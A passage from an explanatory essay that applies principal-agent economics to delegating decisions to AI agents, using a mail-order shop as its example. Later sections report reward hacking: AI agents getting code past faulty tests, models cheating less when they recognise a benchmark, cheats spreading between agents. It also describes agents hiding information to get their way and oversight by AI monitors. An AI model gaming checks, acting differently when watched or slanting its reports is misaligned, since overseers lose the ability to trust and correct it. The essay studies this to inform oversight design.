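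Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the manager starts investigating only when a proposal arrives, and the shop earns nothing from the product line until she approves something. An hour's delay costs her an hour of α*B*. In return she gets some chance *h* of finding her favorite, which is worth (1 − α)*B* more for each of the *T* hours the opportunity lasts. Ignoring interest, checking is worthwhile only if

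*hT* > α/(1 − α).

If a manager has a 10 percent chance of finding the answer in any given hour and α is 0.5, she should immediately approve anything that will be worthless within 10 hours. If α is 0.9, the limit rises to 90 hours. So a manager who mostly trusts her assistant should often approve things without checking them, even when she has several days.

### A subordinate that needs no motivation

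All the reasons for giving up formal authority so far depend on how the subordinate feels about it. To see what is left without them, hold *E* and *e* fixed and subtract the manager's payoff when the assistant has the right from her payoff when she has it. The difference is

*Ee*(1 − α)*B*.

The right to decide matters only when the manager and her subordinate both know the answer and they disagree. In the first row of the table it is worth 3/7 × 2/7 × 1/2, or about 0.06. Its value can be very small but is never negative, so in this model a manager has no reason to give it up unless she has to motivate her subordinate or persuade him to take the job.

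An AI agent comes close to being such a subordinate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) assumes that an AI has no significant effort costs once it has been developed. A shop also doesn't have to offer an AI agent the right to decide in order to get it to take the job. If the shop wants a more thorough search, it can pay for more computing. Aghion and Tirole's model therefore suggests that AI agents would get most of the real authority while people keep the formal right, though Aghion and Tirole were writing about people and did not draw this conclusion themselves.

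The agent can end up making most of the decisions. Suppose the AI agent always knows the answer, so *e* = 1, and the manager's effort still costs *E*². Her condition is then 1 − α = 2*E*. With a congruence of 0.5, she investigates successfully 25 percent of the time, and the agent effectively decides the rest. With a congruence of 0.9, she does so 5 percent of the time. In the two-supplier case, she would then disagree with one in ten of the proposals she understood, so she would overrule 0.5 percent of all proposals. She would approve the other 99.5 percent, and her records might look much the same if she never investigated.

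Aghion and Tirole suggested counting how often bosses overrule their subordinates as one measure of real authority. They warned that the count misses proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. (They also suggested finding out whom people in the organization try to charm.)

*AI as Strategist*, which extends a formal theory of business strategy to AI, assumes that AI does best where data are plentiful and has trouble persuading people where decisions depend on judgment. It concludes that an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is strongest.

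### Approval takes time

Keeping the formal right to decide can slow work down, though the argument for keeping it assumes there is no downside. If an AI agent finishes its search in a minute and the manager looks at her queue twice a day, the work waits several hours even if she approves it without review.

A manager can instead let the agent act first and keep the right to overrule the decision later at a cost, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. Suppose choosing the wrong supplier costs her $40 on a small order and $200 on a large one, and canceling an order costs $100. She will let mistakes on small orders stand but cancel large orders placed with the wrong supplier. This gives her more control than full delegation but less than prior approval. Aghion and Tirole compare this to a president who decides freely but can be impeached by the legislature.

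Avoiding delay is a reason to let an AI agent act before a manager reviews its choice, but not a reason to give it the final decision. Reviewing afterwards only works if somebody can undo what the agent did. If it has sent the deposit to a fraudulent supplier, the right to overrule it the next morning is useless, and the manager should have insisted on approving the payment first.

### Scarce attention and slanted advice

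The model already accounts for the demands on the manager's attention, but an AI agent does not search harder when its boss is busy, so the shop gains no extra initiative by overloading her. That is a reason to give her fewer AI agents than otherwise similar people. But an additional AI agent may cost almost nothing to hire, which is a reason to give her more. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats the number of AI agents that one expert can oversee reliably, without too much fatigue, as a question that designers have to settle.

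The manager can also save her attention for cases where it is likely to help. Hadfield and Koh describe a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which the AI decided alone whenever it was confident enough, and this came close to the best possible arrangement. A shop could do the same if its agent's confidence reliably indicates whether the agent is right.

Slanted advice is a more serious problem for the idea that formal authority has no drawbacks. The subordinate often has information that would make the manager's own search easier, such as a list of suppliers not worth checking. If she has the right to decide, sharing it makes her more likely to pick her own favorite, which gives him β*b*, and less likely to accept his, from which he expected *eb*. Aghion and Tirole show that he shares the information only if β is greater than *e*. The assistant in the first row of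 the table would share it, since its β of 0.5 is greater than its *e* of 0.29.

An AI agent that always knows the answer has *e* = 1, so it fails the test if it has even a slight preference of its own, and would do better by keeping the manager uninformed. If the agent held the formal right to decide, it would have no reason to do this in the basic model, because a better-informed manager could only help it. Her right to overrule the agent could therefore deprive her of information, and the loss would be greatest with the most competent agents. As with biased advice about refunds, this problem arises only if the agent chooses what to disclose in order to get its way.

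A manager does not have to approve proposals she doesn't understand. Aghion and Tirole mention a case where some projects would harm the principal and the subordinate can prove which ones. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate has ruled those out. For example, a shop could refuse to consider any supplier unless its agent attaches the safety certificates and bank references. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is real only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the recommendation. It also notes that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably made people and AI perform better together.

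### When the human needs the motivation

People who work with an AI agent need encouragement even if the agent doesn't. Athey and colleagues adapt the model so that the AI does the principal's share of the search. It finds the project she would want with probability *E*, at no extra cost to her, while a human employee with his own preferences also searches. The employee works harder if he has the final say. If the AI has it, he may "fall asleep at the wheel", because his work matters only when the AI fails to find that project.

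In their numerical example the employee's effort costs him *e*²/2 and his favorite project is worth 1 to him. If the AI has the final say, he chooses *e* = 1 − *E*, and the principal gets *E* + α(1 − *E*)² of her best payoff. With α = 0.9 this gives:

| AI finds the answer | Employee finds the answer | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 0.90 |
| 25% of the time | 75% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.73 |
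| 75% | 25% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |
| Always | 0% | 1.00 |

The principal is better off with the AI than without it only if the AI finds the answer more than 89 percent of the time. Below 44 percent, every improvement in the AI's reliability makes her worse off, so she would prefer a less reliable one. Giving the employee the final say would not make a mediocre AI worth having here, because he would still rely on it when his own search failed. Under that arrangement, she would want the AI only if it succeeded at least 90 percent of the time.

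The example depends on an employee who works extremely hard when left alone. If his favorite project were worth only 0.5 to him, he would find the answer half the time without an AI, and every improvement in the AI would help the principal. Even with the original numbers, she does best with either no AI or the best one available. Athey and colleagues show that a deliberately weakened AI can be best when effort responds to incentives in other ways, but this looks like a narrow case, and it disappears as the AI approaches perfect reliability.

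They also describe an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions the employee dislikes so much that he works hard to avoid them. Miller (2020) gives Athey's example of hiring managers who favor people like themselves. If an unbiased AI ranks the applicants and the managers have the final say, they may work harder, reading every application to build a case for their own candidate, but hiring may not become fairer.

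Paying people to stay alert has a similar problem. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer 10 cents of effort and catches any error the AI has made, and the shop pays a bonus for each correct final answer. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $1 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the bonus has to be at least $100, and the shop pays it in nearly every case. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) credits Bastani and Cachon with this result.

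According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a company in this position may reasonably choose a less reliable AI, or drop human review and accept occasional failures. But the problem comes largely from paying reviewers for accuracy. If the company could verify the errors they caught, a $100 bonus for each one would cost only 10 cents per case on average.

People's effort may drop suddenly as an AI becomes more reliable. In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people make a full effort until the AI's reliability passes a threshold, then cut back, and productivity falls.

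### When a boss's interference helps

In the models so far, whatever the boss or the AI finds out makes the employee's own work less useful. Orzach and Quist (2024) point out in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* that this is an assumption. Steve Jobs once asked Apple's designers for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one, yet the designers often said that his interference motivated them. In Orzach and Quist's model, the employee looks for an idea, and the boss then investigates whether it is good.

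Suppose half of a designer's ideas are worth 10 to both him and his boss. A quarter are flops that lose each of them 8. The remaining quarter are beautiful but expensive designs that are worth 6 to him and lose her 2. If she approves everything without looking, his average idea is worth 4.5 to him. If she always investigates, she rejects the flops and the expensive ideas, and the average rises to 5. He loses some projects he wanted, but she saves him from his failures, so he has more reason to work. If the expensive ideas were worth 10 to him, the average would be 5.5 without her scrutiny and 5 with it, and her interference would discourage him.

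The boss's scrutiny motivates the employee when the ideas she rejects would, on average, have been bad for him too. This weakens the case for giving up formal authority even over human employees. It also suggests that Athey and colleagues' result depends on what the AI does. The employee may become lazy if the AI finds answers before he does, but he could become more willing to try things if it catches his embarrassing mistakes.

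### Who writes the list of options?

Aghion and Tirole assume that a manager who investigates successfully will find her favorite among all the projects. If an AI agent has cut forty suppliers to three, she can only find her favorite among those three, however carefully she reads. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even though managers still give final approval.

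Park is mostly concerned with the company that sells the model. In training the model, the company builds in value judgments that the customer cannot see or renegotiate, so the customer delegates to a system whose limits the company has set. Park calls this stacked delegation. The "behavioural feasible set" is the range of recommendations the system can realistically produce within those limits, whatever instructions the customer writes.

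Park tested whether pressure would make four models abandon the more scrupulous option in 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the choice is to keep producing or to halt and find the source. Park asked each question 50 times in neutral terms, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors. Before alignment training, which trains a model toward values such as safety and honesty, a small Llama model switched in 20 of the 30 cases where it had favored the more scrupulous option. After that training, it switched in 5 of 57. GPT-5 mini switched in 15 of 60 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 1 of 60.

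In a separate ranking task, the Llama model put shareholders first 69 percent of the time before alignment training and 28 percent after. Its preference for customers rose from 8 to 42 percent. The trained model weighed the groups almost as unevenly as before but favored different ones.

These results are weaker evidence about authority than they may seem. Where the untrained Llama model favored the scrupulous option, it did so only 58 percent of the time on average, so a small influence was enough to change its preference. A model that still recommends halting production after being told that shareholders want higher returns may simply be giving good advice. No managers took part, so the experiment shows that some models' recommendations are hard to change but doesn't show that anyone follows them.

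The differences between vendors are harder to dismiss. On dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini switched in seven of nine cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in one. A shop that changes vendors, or whose vendor updates the model, may therefore get a different list of suppliers even though nobody there has changed the agent's permissions. Park recommends repeating such tests after every update.

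## What should happen to delegation when checking becomes cheaper?

Suppose the mail-order shop buys a tool that lets the manager check her assistant's decisions with much less effort. She might delegate more, because she can catch his mistakes more easily, or less, because she can easily make the decisions herself. Economic theory gives no single answer, because "checking" can mean learning enough to make the decision oneself or reviewing afterwards whether someone else did the job properly.

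### Finding the answer and checking the work

The manager investigated suppliers to choose one herself. If that kind of investigation becomes cheaper, she does more of it and her assistant does less. With a congruence of 0.5 and the costs used earlier, she found the answer 43 percent of the time, and the assistant's choice was used in 28 percent of the projects that went ahead. If her effort costs a quarter less, she finds the answer 60 percent of the time and his share falls to 12 percent. If it costs half as much, she always finds the answer and he stops looking.

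Aghion and Tirole found that making investigation easier can even lower the manager's payoff, though it can also raise it. Suppose congruence is 0.9 and effort *e* lowers the assistant's payoff by *e*²/2. If effort *E* lowers the manager's payoff by *E*², she seldom investigates, he finds the answer 91 percent of the time, and her payoff is 0.83. If a tool reduces that loss to 0.6*E*², she finds the answer a third of the time, but he searches less and finds it only 67 percent of the time, and her payoff falls to 0.67. She would be better off without the tool, but once she has it, he won't believe a promise not to use it. An AI agent that searches just as hard whatever its boss does would not cause this problem.

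Checking afterwards has the opposite effect on delegation. If closer checks for double payments make the assistant more careful, the manager can safely leave more refunds to him.

Better measurement of results can also give a subordinate more real authority. If the shop can measure the profit from a new product line and pay the assistant a share, he searches harder. The manager also has less to gain from interfering, because she keeps less of the profit. Aghion and Tirole thought this explained how General Electric ran its businesses in the 1980s. Headquarters left the managers of its mature businesses largely alone and gave them strict budgets and bonuses. It was much more involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good bonus schemes were harder to design.

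### Passing the exceptions up

A boss may also get involved because a subordinate asks for help. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model of this, which economists call a knowledge hierarchy, workers handle routine problems and pass the ones they can't solve to someone who knows more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that he worked fairly hard, "but on exceptions".

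This arrangement saves the expert's time. If a worker can solve a share *z* of problems, and each request for help takes the expert a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem, one expert can support

*n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. If workers can solve 80 percent of problems and each request takes a tenth of the time, she can support 50 of them.

How much the workers should know depends on what it costs to train them and what it costs when they ask for help. In a simplified version, training an assistant to handle a share *z* of refunds costs (*k*/2)*z*² per refund, because unusual cases cost more to prepare for. Each refund he passes to the manager costs *a* in the manager's time. The total cost per refund, (*k*/2)*z*² + *a*(1 − *z*), is lowest when *z* = *a*/*k*. If *k* is $10 and *a* is $6, he should handle 60 percent of refunds himself. If training becomes cheaper and *k*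 falls to $7.50, he should handle 80 percent. If asking becomes cheaper instead and *a* falls to $3, he should handle 30 percent.

Decisions therefore move down the hierarchy when knowledge becomes easier to acquire and up when communication becomes easier. A computer system can have either effect, depending on whether employees mainly use it to look things up or to ask headquarters. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey of this literature, found that the early evidence had confirmed many of the theory's main implications.

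In Garicano's model, a worker always knows when he is stuck. An AI agent that mistakes a hard case for an easy one will not ask for help, however easy asking becomes. Companies can have a second AI look for such cases, but that AI can miss them too. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), AI monitors now do most of the review of AI research and development at the leading AI companies, and less than 0.01 percent of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper suggests measuring how reliably human reviewers catch problems once the monitors' gaps and failures are taken into account. Counting only how well people handle the cases that reach them would make the system look safer than it is.

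### When the boss doesn't know what should be done

Checking how an employee spends his time is useful only if the boss knows how the employee should be spending it. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions, watches what the project manager does, and pays him a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it lets the manager there decide and ties his pay to the project's profit.

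The evidence Prendergast collected doesn't support the standard theory, which predicted that employers would use performance pay less where results depend more on luck, because they have to compensate employees for the less certain income. Of eleven studies, mostly of executives, three found less performance pay where risk was higher, three found more, and five found no clear relationship. All three studies of sharecroppers found that they kept a larger share of the crop where returns were more variable. Companies were also more likely to franchise their riskier outlets, and franchising ties the operator's income closely to results.

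Whether a company should delegate depends on what headquarters knows. Suppose the right plan earns the company $1,000 a week and a wrong one earns nothing. The local manager knows the right plan, but the company has to spend $200 a week measuring results to give him a reason to choose it, so delegating earns $800. If headquarters picks the right plan 95 percent of the time in Canada and 50 percent of the time in Armenia, giving orders earns an average of $950 in Canada and $500 in Armenia, so the company should delegate only in Armenia.

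If the cost of measuring results falls to $30, delegating earns $970 and is better in both countries. If the company instead finds a cheap way to learn about Armenia that lets headquarters pick the right plan there 90 percent of the time, headquarters should take back the Armenian decisions.

The argument requires good measures of results. Prendergast points out that if a manager in Armenia can doctor the accounts more easily than one in Canada, paying by results may work worse in Armenia, and the prediction can reverse. This may be why General Electric's headquarters stayed close to its most uncertain businesses, although Prendergast's theory might seem to imply that it should have delegated them.

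Only part of this carries over to AI agents. A shop that has never sold in Brazil has good reason to let a well-informed AI agent choose the products, since the manager's instructions would be mostly guesses. But the shop can't give the agent a share of the profit. Measuring sales and replacing the agent if they are poor would limit the damage, but it doesn't necessarily give the agent a reason to choose well.

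### AI agents as workers and advisers

Ide and Talamàs put AI into Garicano's hierarchy. Their AI agents all have the same knowledge, and computing power is so plentiful that only people's time limits how much people and AI can do together. An autonomous AI agent can handle problems itself or advise a person who is stuck, while a non-autonomous one can only advise. Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a worker before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was an expert.

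For their diagrams, they assume that people's knowledge is spread evenly from nothing to everything and that answering a request for help takes half as long as working on a problem. The basic AI can solve 42.5 percent of problems and the advanced one 85 percent. Solving their model with these numbers gives the following wages, where 1 is the value of one solved problem.

| | Least knowledgeable person | Most knowledgeable person |
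|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Less capable AI (42.5%), advice only | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Less capable AI, autonomous | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| More capable AI (85%), advice only | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| More capable AI, autonomous | 0.43 | 2.00 |

The least knowledgeable person does best with an AI that can only advise. Computing power then has no other use, so advice is free and she keeps the full value of what it lets her produce. An autonomous AI could solve problems itself instead of helping her, so its advice has a price. The most knowledgeable person prefers an autonomous AI because it handles routine work for her and passes her only the hard problems. She loses only if the AI can solve every problem, since then it never needs her help.

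An autonomous AI always lowers the wage of a person who knows exactly as much as it does. With the advanced AI, that person's wage falls from 1.00 to 0.85. A basic autonomous AI also moves some workers up into solving exceptions, while an advanced one moves some experts down into routine work.

In the model, total output is higher if the AI is autonomous, because an AI that can only advise leaves some computing power idle. But the model leaves out the harm an AI agent can do. An agent in the model that can't solve a problem produces nothing, whereas a real agent that wrongly pays out $400 costs the shop $400. Nobody in the model checks anyone's work either. The model therefore shows what a company could gain from autonomy before subtracting the cost of mistakes and checking.

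### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A company could also divide the work case by case, according to how sure the AI is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this in the fact-checking experiment mentioned earlier. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could look things up online, and they earned 35 cents per correct answer plus a chance at a larger prize. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. The researchers adjusted its estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it rated 70 percent likely to be true were true.

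In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's estimate of the chance that the statement was true. They were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had copied the AI. But when the AI put the chance at 50 percent, they were right 62 percent of the time, much better than the AI. When it put the chance below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the chance at 50 percent.

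Agarwal and colleagues used these results to work out which arrangement should do best. They then tested five arrangements on a new group, whose members each judged 40 statements.

| Who decides | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, told only whether the AI's estimate is low, middling or high | 72.5% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
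| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI alone would have been right about 73.3 percent of the time. The best arrangement improved on that by only 1.6 percentage points, but it also cut the average human time per statement to 20 seconds, from 45 when people were shown every estimate. The gains came from giving each case to either the AI or a person, whichever was better at it. Showing people the AI's estimate on the uncertain cases made no significant difference.

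People made poor use of the AI's estimates mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues found that participants gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimates but too much to their own information. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. If this is typical, telling reviewers how often they are wrong may help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

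A shop could use the same approach for refunds, but only if it knows how often its AI agent is right at each level of confidence. The researchers could work this out because they had thousands of statements with known answers, but a shop with a new product has no such record. The researchers also counted every mistake as equally bad, but a wrong $5,000 payment is far worse for a shop than a wrong $5 one.

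### When is a review worth its cost?

Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from a wrong action, and *R* the cost of a review. Reviewing every action in advance pays when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *R*.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which people caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and an automated check caught 89 percent. At these catch rates, if a person's review costs $2, it is worthwhile only when the expected loss *pL* exceeds 2/0.136, or about $15. If the automated check costs one cent, the threshold is about one cent.

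The table turns this into a spending limit by showing how large the loss from a wrong action must be before each kind of review is worth doing.

| Chance that an action is wrong | Person's review, $2 | Automated check, 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $735 | $0.56 |
| 1 in 500 | $7,353 | $5.62 |
| 1 in 5,000 | $73,529 | $56 |

As an AI agent becomes more reliable, the shop should let it take larger actions without a person's approval. The automated check is still worth running on much smaller actions.

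Paying for both automated and human review of ordinary actions makes little sense. In Anthropic's test, the automated check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people stopped only 6 of those. Adding human review would therefore have raised the overall catch rate for dangerous commands by only about 0.6 percentage points. At $2 a review, it is worth the money only if the expected loss from an unchecked action is above about $350.

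Paying for a better review may make more sense. Suppose a manager who opens the file and calls the customer catches 80 percent of mistakes, at a cost of $20. This is better than the $2 review whenever the expected loss is above about $27. The $2 review isn't worth doing below $15, so it is the better choice only in the narrow range between $15 and about $27.

Mistakes may become rarer but larger as the shop gives a better agent bigger jobs. Suppose the old agent gets one action in 50 wrong and each mistake costs $1,000. The expected loss is $20 per action, so a $2 review that reliably catches mistakes pays for itself. A new agent is wrong one time in 500. If each of its mistakes costs $5,000, the expected loss falls to $10 per action, and the review saves less but still pays for itself. If each costs $20,000, the expected loss rises to $40, and the shop has more reason to review the new agent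 than the old one.

The expected loss will also be harder to estimate. If an agent is wrong one time in 5,000, a manager who has carefully read 1,000 of its actions has an 82 percent chance of having seen no mistakes. She could easily believe it is wrong one time in 50,000, which would make the expected loss look ten times smaller. And if one mistake could bankrupt the shop, she should give it more weight than its average cost suggests.

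False alarms also matter more when mistakes are rare. Suppose an automated check wrongly stops 1 percent of good actions. If one action in 1,000 is wrong, the check stops about ten good actions for every bad one it catches. If sorting out each false alarm takes $2 of the manager's time, the check costs about three cents an action instead of one.

Cheap automated checks work best for actions that anyone would recognize as wrong, such as deleting the customer database. They let the shop monitor much of what its agent does instead of approving it in advance. But to judge whether the agent has picked the best supplier, the checking system would have to research the suppliers itself. The manager could then use its answer to make the choice, so this kind of checking may return the decision to her.

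### Checks that also deter

The rule above treats *p* as fixed, but people make fewer careless mistakes if they expect somebody to check. Suppose the assistant saves 50 cents' worth of effort each time he approves a refund without opening the file. The manager reads one refund in 20, and he loses $20 of his bonus if she catches him. Skipping a file then costs him $1 on average, which is more than the effort it saves, so he opens every file, including those she won't read.

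An AI agent may not be more careful because someone checks its work. If it isn't, reading 5 percent of its refunds lets the manager correct at most 5 percent of its mistakes. To reduce the other mistakes, she has to use what she finds, perhaps by rewriting the instructions or lowering the refund limit. So a sample large enough to keep a human assistant careful may be too small for an AI agent with the same error rate.

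Developers can produce something like deterrence by penalizing mistakes in training. The agent might then learn to be careful all the time, or only when someone seems likely to be checking. In the second case, the manager's sample would make the agent look more reliable than it is, unless the agent couldn't tell which refunds she was going to read.

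## Why is delegation often limited to work that can be measured?

A manager who reads a sample of refunds can see whether the assistant paid the right amounts, but it is much harder for her to tell whether he noticed that customers keep returning the same kettle. If she pays him only for what she can count, he has a reason to neglect the rest. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) works out how strong a reward should be in this situation. In most earlier models, the subordinate had a single task, and those models couldn't explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage.

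### One task counted, the other not

Suppose the assistant divides his effort between clearing refunds, which the shop counts, and finding out why products fail, which nobody can measure. He earns a bonus of α for each hour's worth of refunds. As long as he still does some of both, the best bonus is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

Here *B*₁ is what an extra hour on refunds is worth to the shop, and *B*₂ is what an extra hour on faults is worth. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiresome as he does more of it. *C*₁₂ measures how much an hour on one task adds to the burden of an hour on the other. His dislike of risk is *r*, and σ² is the variance of the random error in the count.

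The denominator reflects the older reason for weak bonuses, which is that the shop must compensate the assistant for an uncertain income. The numerator reflects the reason Holmstrom and Milgrom added. When the bonus draws him toward refunds, he has less energy for faults, and the shop loses *B*₂ for each hour he no longer spends on them.

Suppose an extra hour of his work is worth $20 to the shop on refunds and $40 on faults. Each hour he spends on a task raises his effort cost for another hour by $10 on that task and $5 on the other. He likes the work enough to do two hours of each without a bonus. With a bonus of $15 an hour on refunds, he does four hours of refunds and one hour of faults. The shop gains $120 from his work either way, but he now works five hours instead of four, and the shop has to pay him $15 more in total to make up for the extra effort. The numerator of the formula is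 20 − 40 × 5/10 = 0, so the best bonus is zero.

This is true even if the shop counts refunds perfectly and the assistant doesn't mind risk, since *r* and σ² appear only in the denominator. If an hour on faults were worth $60 and he didn't mind risk, the formula would give −$10, a fine for clearing refunds. He could avoid the fine by leaving some refunds uncounted, so the best bonus is still zero. The result depends on the two tasks competing for his energy. If looking into faults made refunds easier, *C*₁₂ would be negative and the bonus should be larger than $20.

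In an extreme case, an hour of attention costs him the same wherever he spends it. Any bonus for refunds, however small, then draws all of his attention to them. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this case to explain why contracts for remodeling a home rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be miserable for the homeowner. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. A homeowner who paid for punctuality might get a punctual contractor who skimps on everything else. (Homeowners also keep changing their plans, which would make a deadline hard to enforce, as Holmstrom and Milgrom admit.)

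### Salaries, separate jobs and rules

When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, so they kept at least 90 cents of each extra dollar, before costs. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit, although the restaurants were otherwise very similar. A salaried manager given the same share of sales might ruin the restaurant's equipment or reputation to sell more burgers this month, whereas a franchisee has a reason not to, because he profits from the restaurant's long-term value.

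The theory explains the gap well, but it doesn't easily explain another fact about franchising. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, riskier returns strengthen the case for salaried managers, but the studies Prendergast collected found that companies were more likely to franchise their riskier outlets.

Another solution is to split the job. If one person clears refunds all day and another investigates faults, the first can earn a large bonus without neglecting other work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that even when two workers are identical, the employer should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest to measure. Their proof relies on the cost of making people bear risk, so it doesn't apply directly to AI agents, but the simpler argument about diverted attention does. Splitting the job works only if the tasks can be separated, and the speed and accuracy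 of a refund decision can't be assigned to different workers.

Employers can also restrict what else a subordinate does. Suppose the assistant's work is worth $25 an hour to the shop, while running personal errands during the day is worth $30 to him for the first hour and $10 for the second. If he earns only a salary, he takes both hours, which benefits him by $40 and costs the shop $50, so the shop should ban errands. If he earns $20 for each hour's worth of refunds, he takes only the first hour. That benefits him by $30 and costs the shop $25, so the shop should allow errands and pay him a slightly lower salary.

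Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that rigid bureaucratic rules can make sense when work is hard to measure. This suggests that permission lists for AI agents should also be strictest where a company can't tell how well the agent is doing. Unlike an employee, an AI agent has no personal errands to restrict, but the company can still take away permissions that would help it fake a result, such as editing the tests its work has to pass.

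### Measures that give the wrong weights

So far, the count has accurately measured the part of the job it covers. The economist George Baker, whose model Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, studied measures that give the wrong weight to different cases. Suppose the shop pays the assistant by points for closed complaints, and half the complaints are easy and half are hard. A unit of effort on an easy complaint earns him 3 points and is worth $1 to the shop. A unit of effort on a hard one earns him 1 point and is worth $3. Putting *e* units of effort into a complaint costs him *e*²/2 dollars.

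If the shop pays β dollars a point, he puts 3β units into each easy complaint and β into each hard one. For one complaint of each kind, the value to the shop minus his cost of effort is

6β − 5β².

The gain is highest, at $1.80, when the bonus is 60 cents a point. If the points matched what the effort was worth, the shop could pay a dollar a point and the gain would be $5. With the distorted points, a dollar a point yields a gain of only $1, and anything above $1.20 is worse than no bonus. The assistant doesn't mind risk and the points contain no random error, so the wrong weights are the only reason the best bonus is so low.

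### Reward hacking

Some of these problems disappear with an AI agent. It isn't averse to uncertain income, so *r* is zero, and random errors in a score tend to average out over a long training run. It also doesn't get tired, and with enough computing power it can clear the refunds and look into the kettles on the same afternoon. One task takes effort away from the other only if the agent has limited time or steps.

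But more computing doesn't fix a wrong measure. If an action raises the score without helping the shop, an agent that has learned to raise its score may take it, and a more capable agent can find more such actions. AI researchers call exploiting a flawed measure in this way reward hacking, and people do it too. In 1989 a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students the answers to questions on statewide tests to improve her performance rating.

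How often AI agents cheat depends on the model and the test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tentative figures from an unfinished benchmark, in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and its Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. If that is typical, tests that are recognizable as tests will make Fable 5.2 seem more honest than it is.

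### Cheating that spreads

Agents that work in teams can also learn from each other to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. The agent was instructed not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it got its code past the faulty test.

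Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone, compared with 33 percent in the first round of teamwork, before they had seen anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions included that sentence, and agents in teams cheated in 4 of 68 when theirs did not. The rule against cheating was the same in both conditions, and the sentence only added what the system would measure.

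Vaid then put cheats by other agents into the record of past submissions, marked as accepted.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% cheated | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the wrong test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Given its 30 percent rate on the other benchmark, this result probably reflects this kind of task more than its general honesty.

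Rejecting cheats didn't always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated as well. The earlier rule for when a review is worthwhile assumed that catching a wrong action prevents the whole loss, but some of the loss still happens if other agents can read the rejected work. Removing that work from the record might help, but Vaid didn't test that.

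Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came before the record marked the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20 percent of agents cheated when the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was already marked as accepted. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Three rounds after the first agents could have copied the cheater, 30 percent of agents were cheating without warnings, compared with 12 percent when honest agents posted them.

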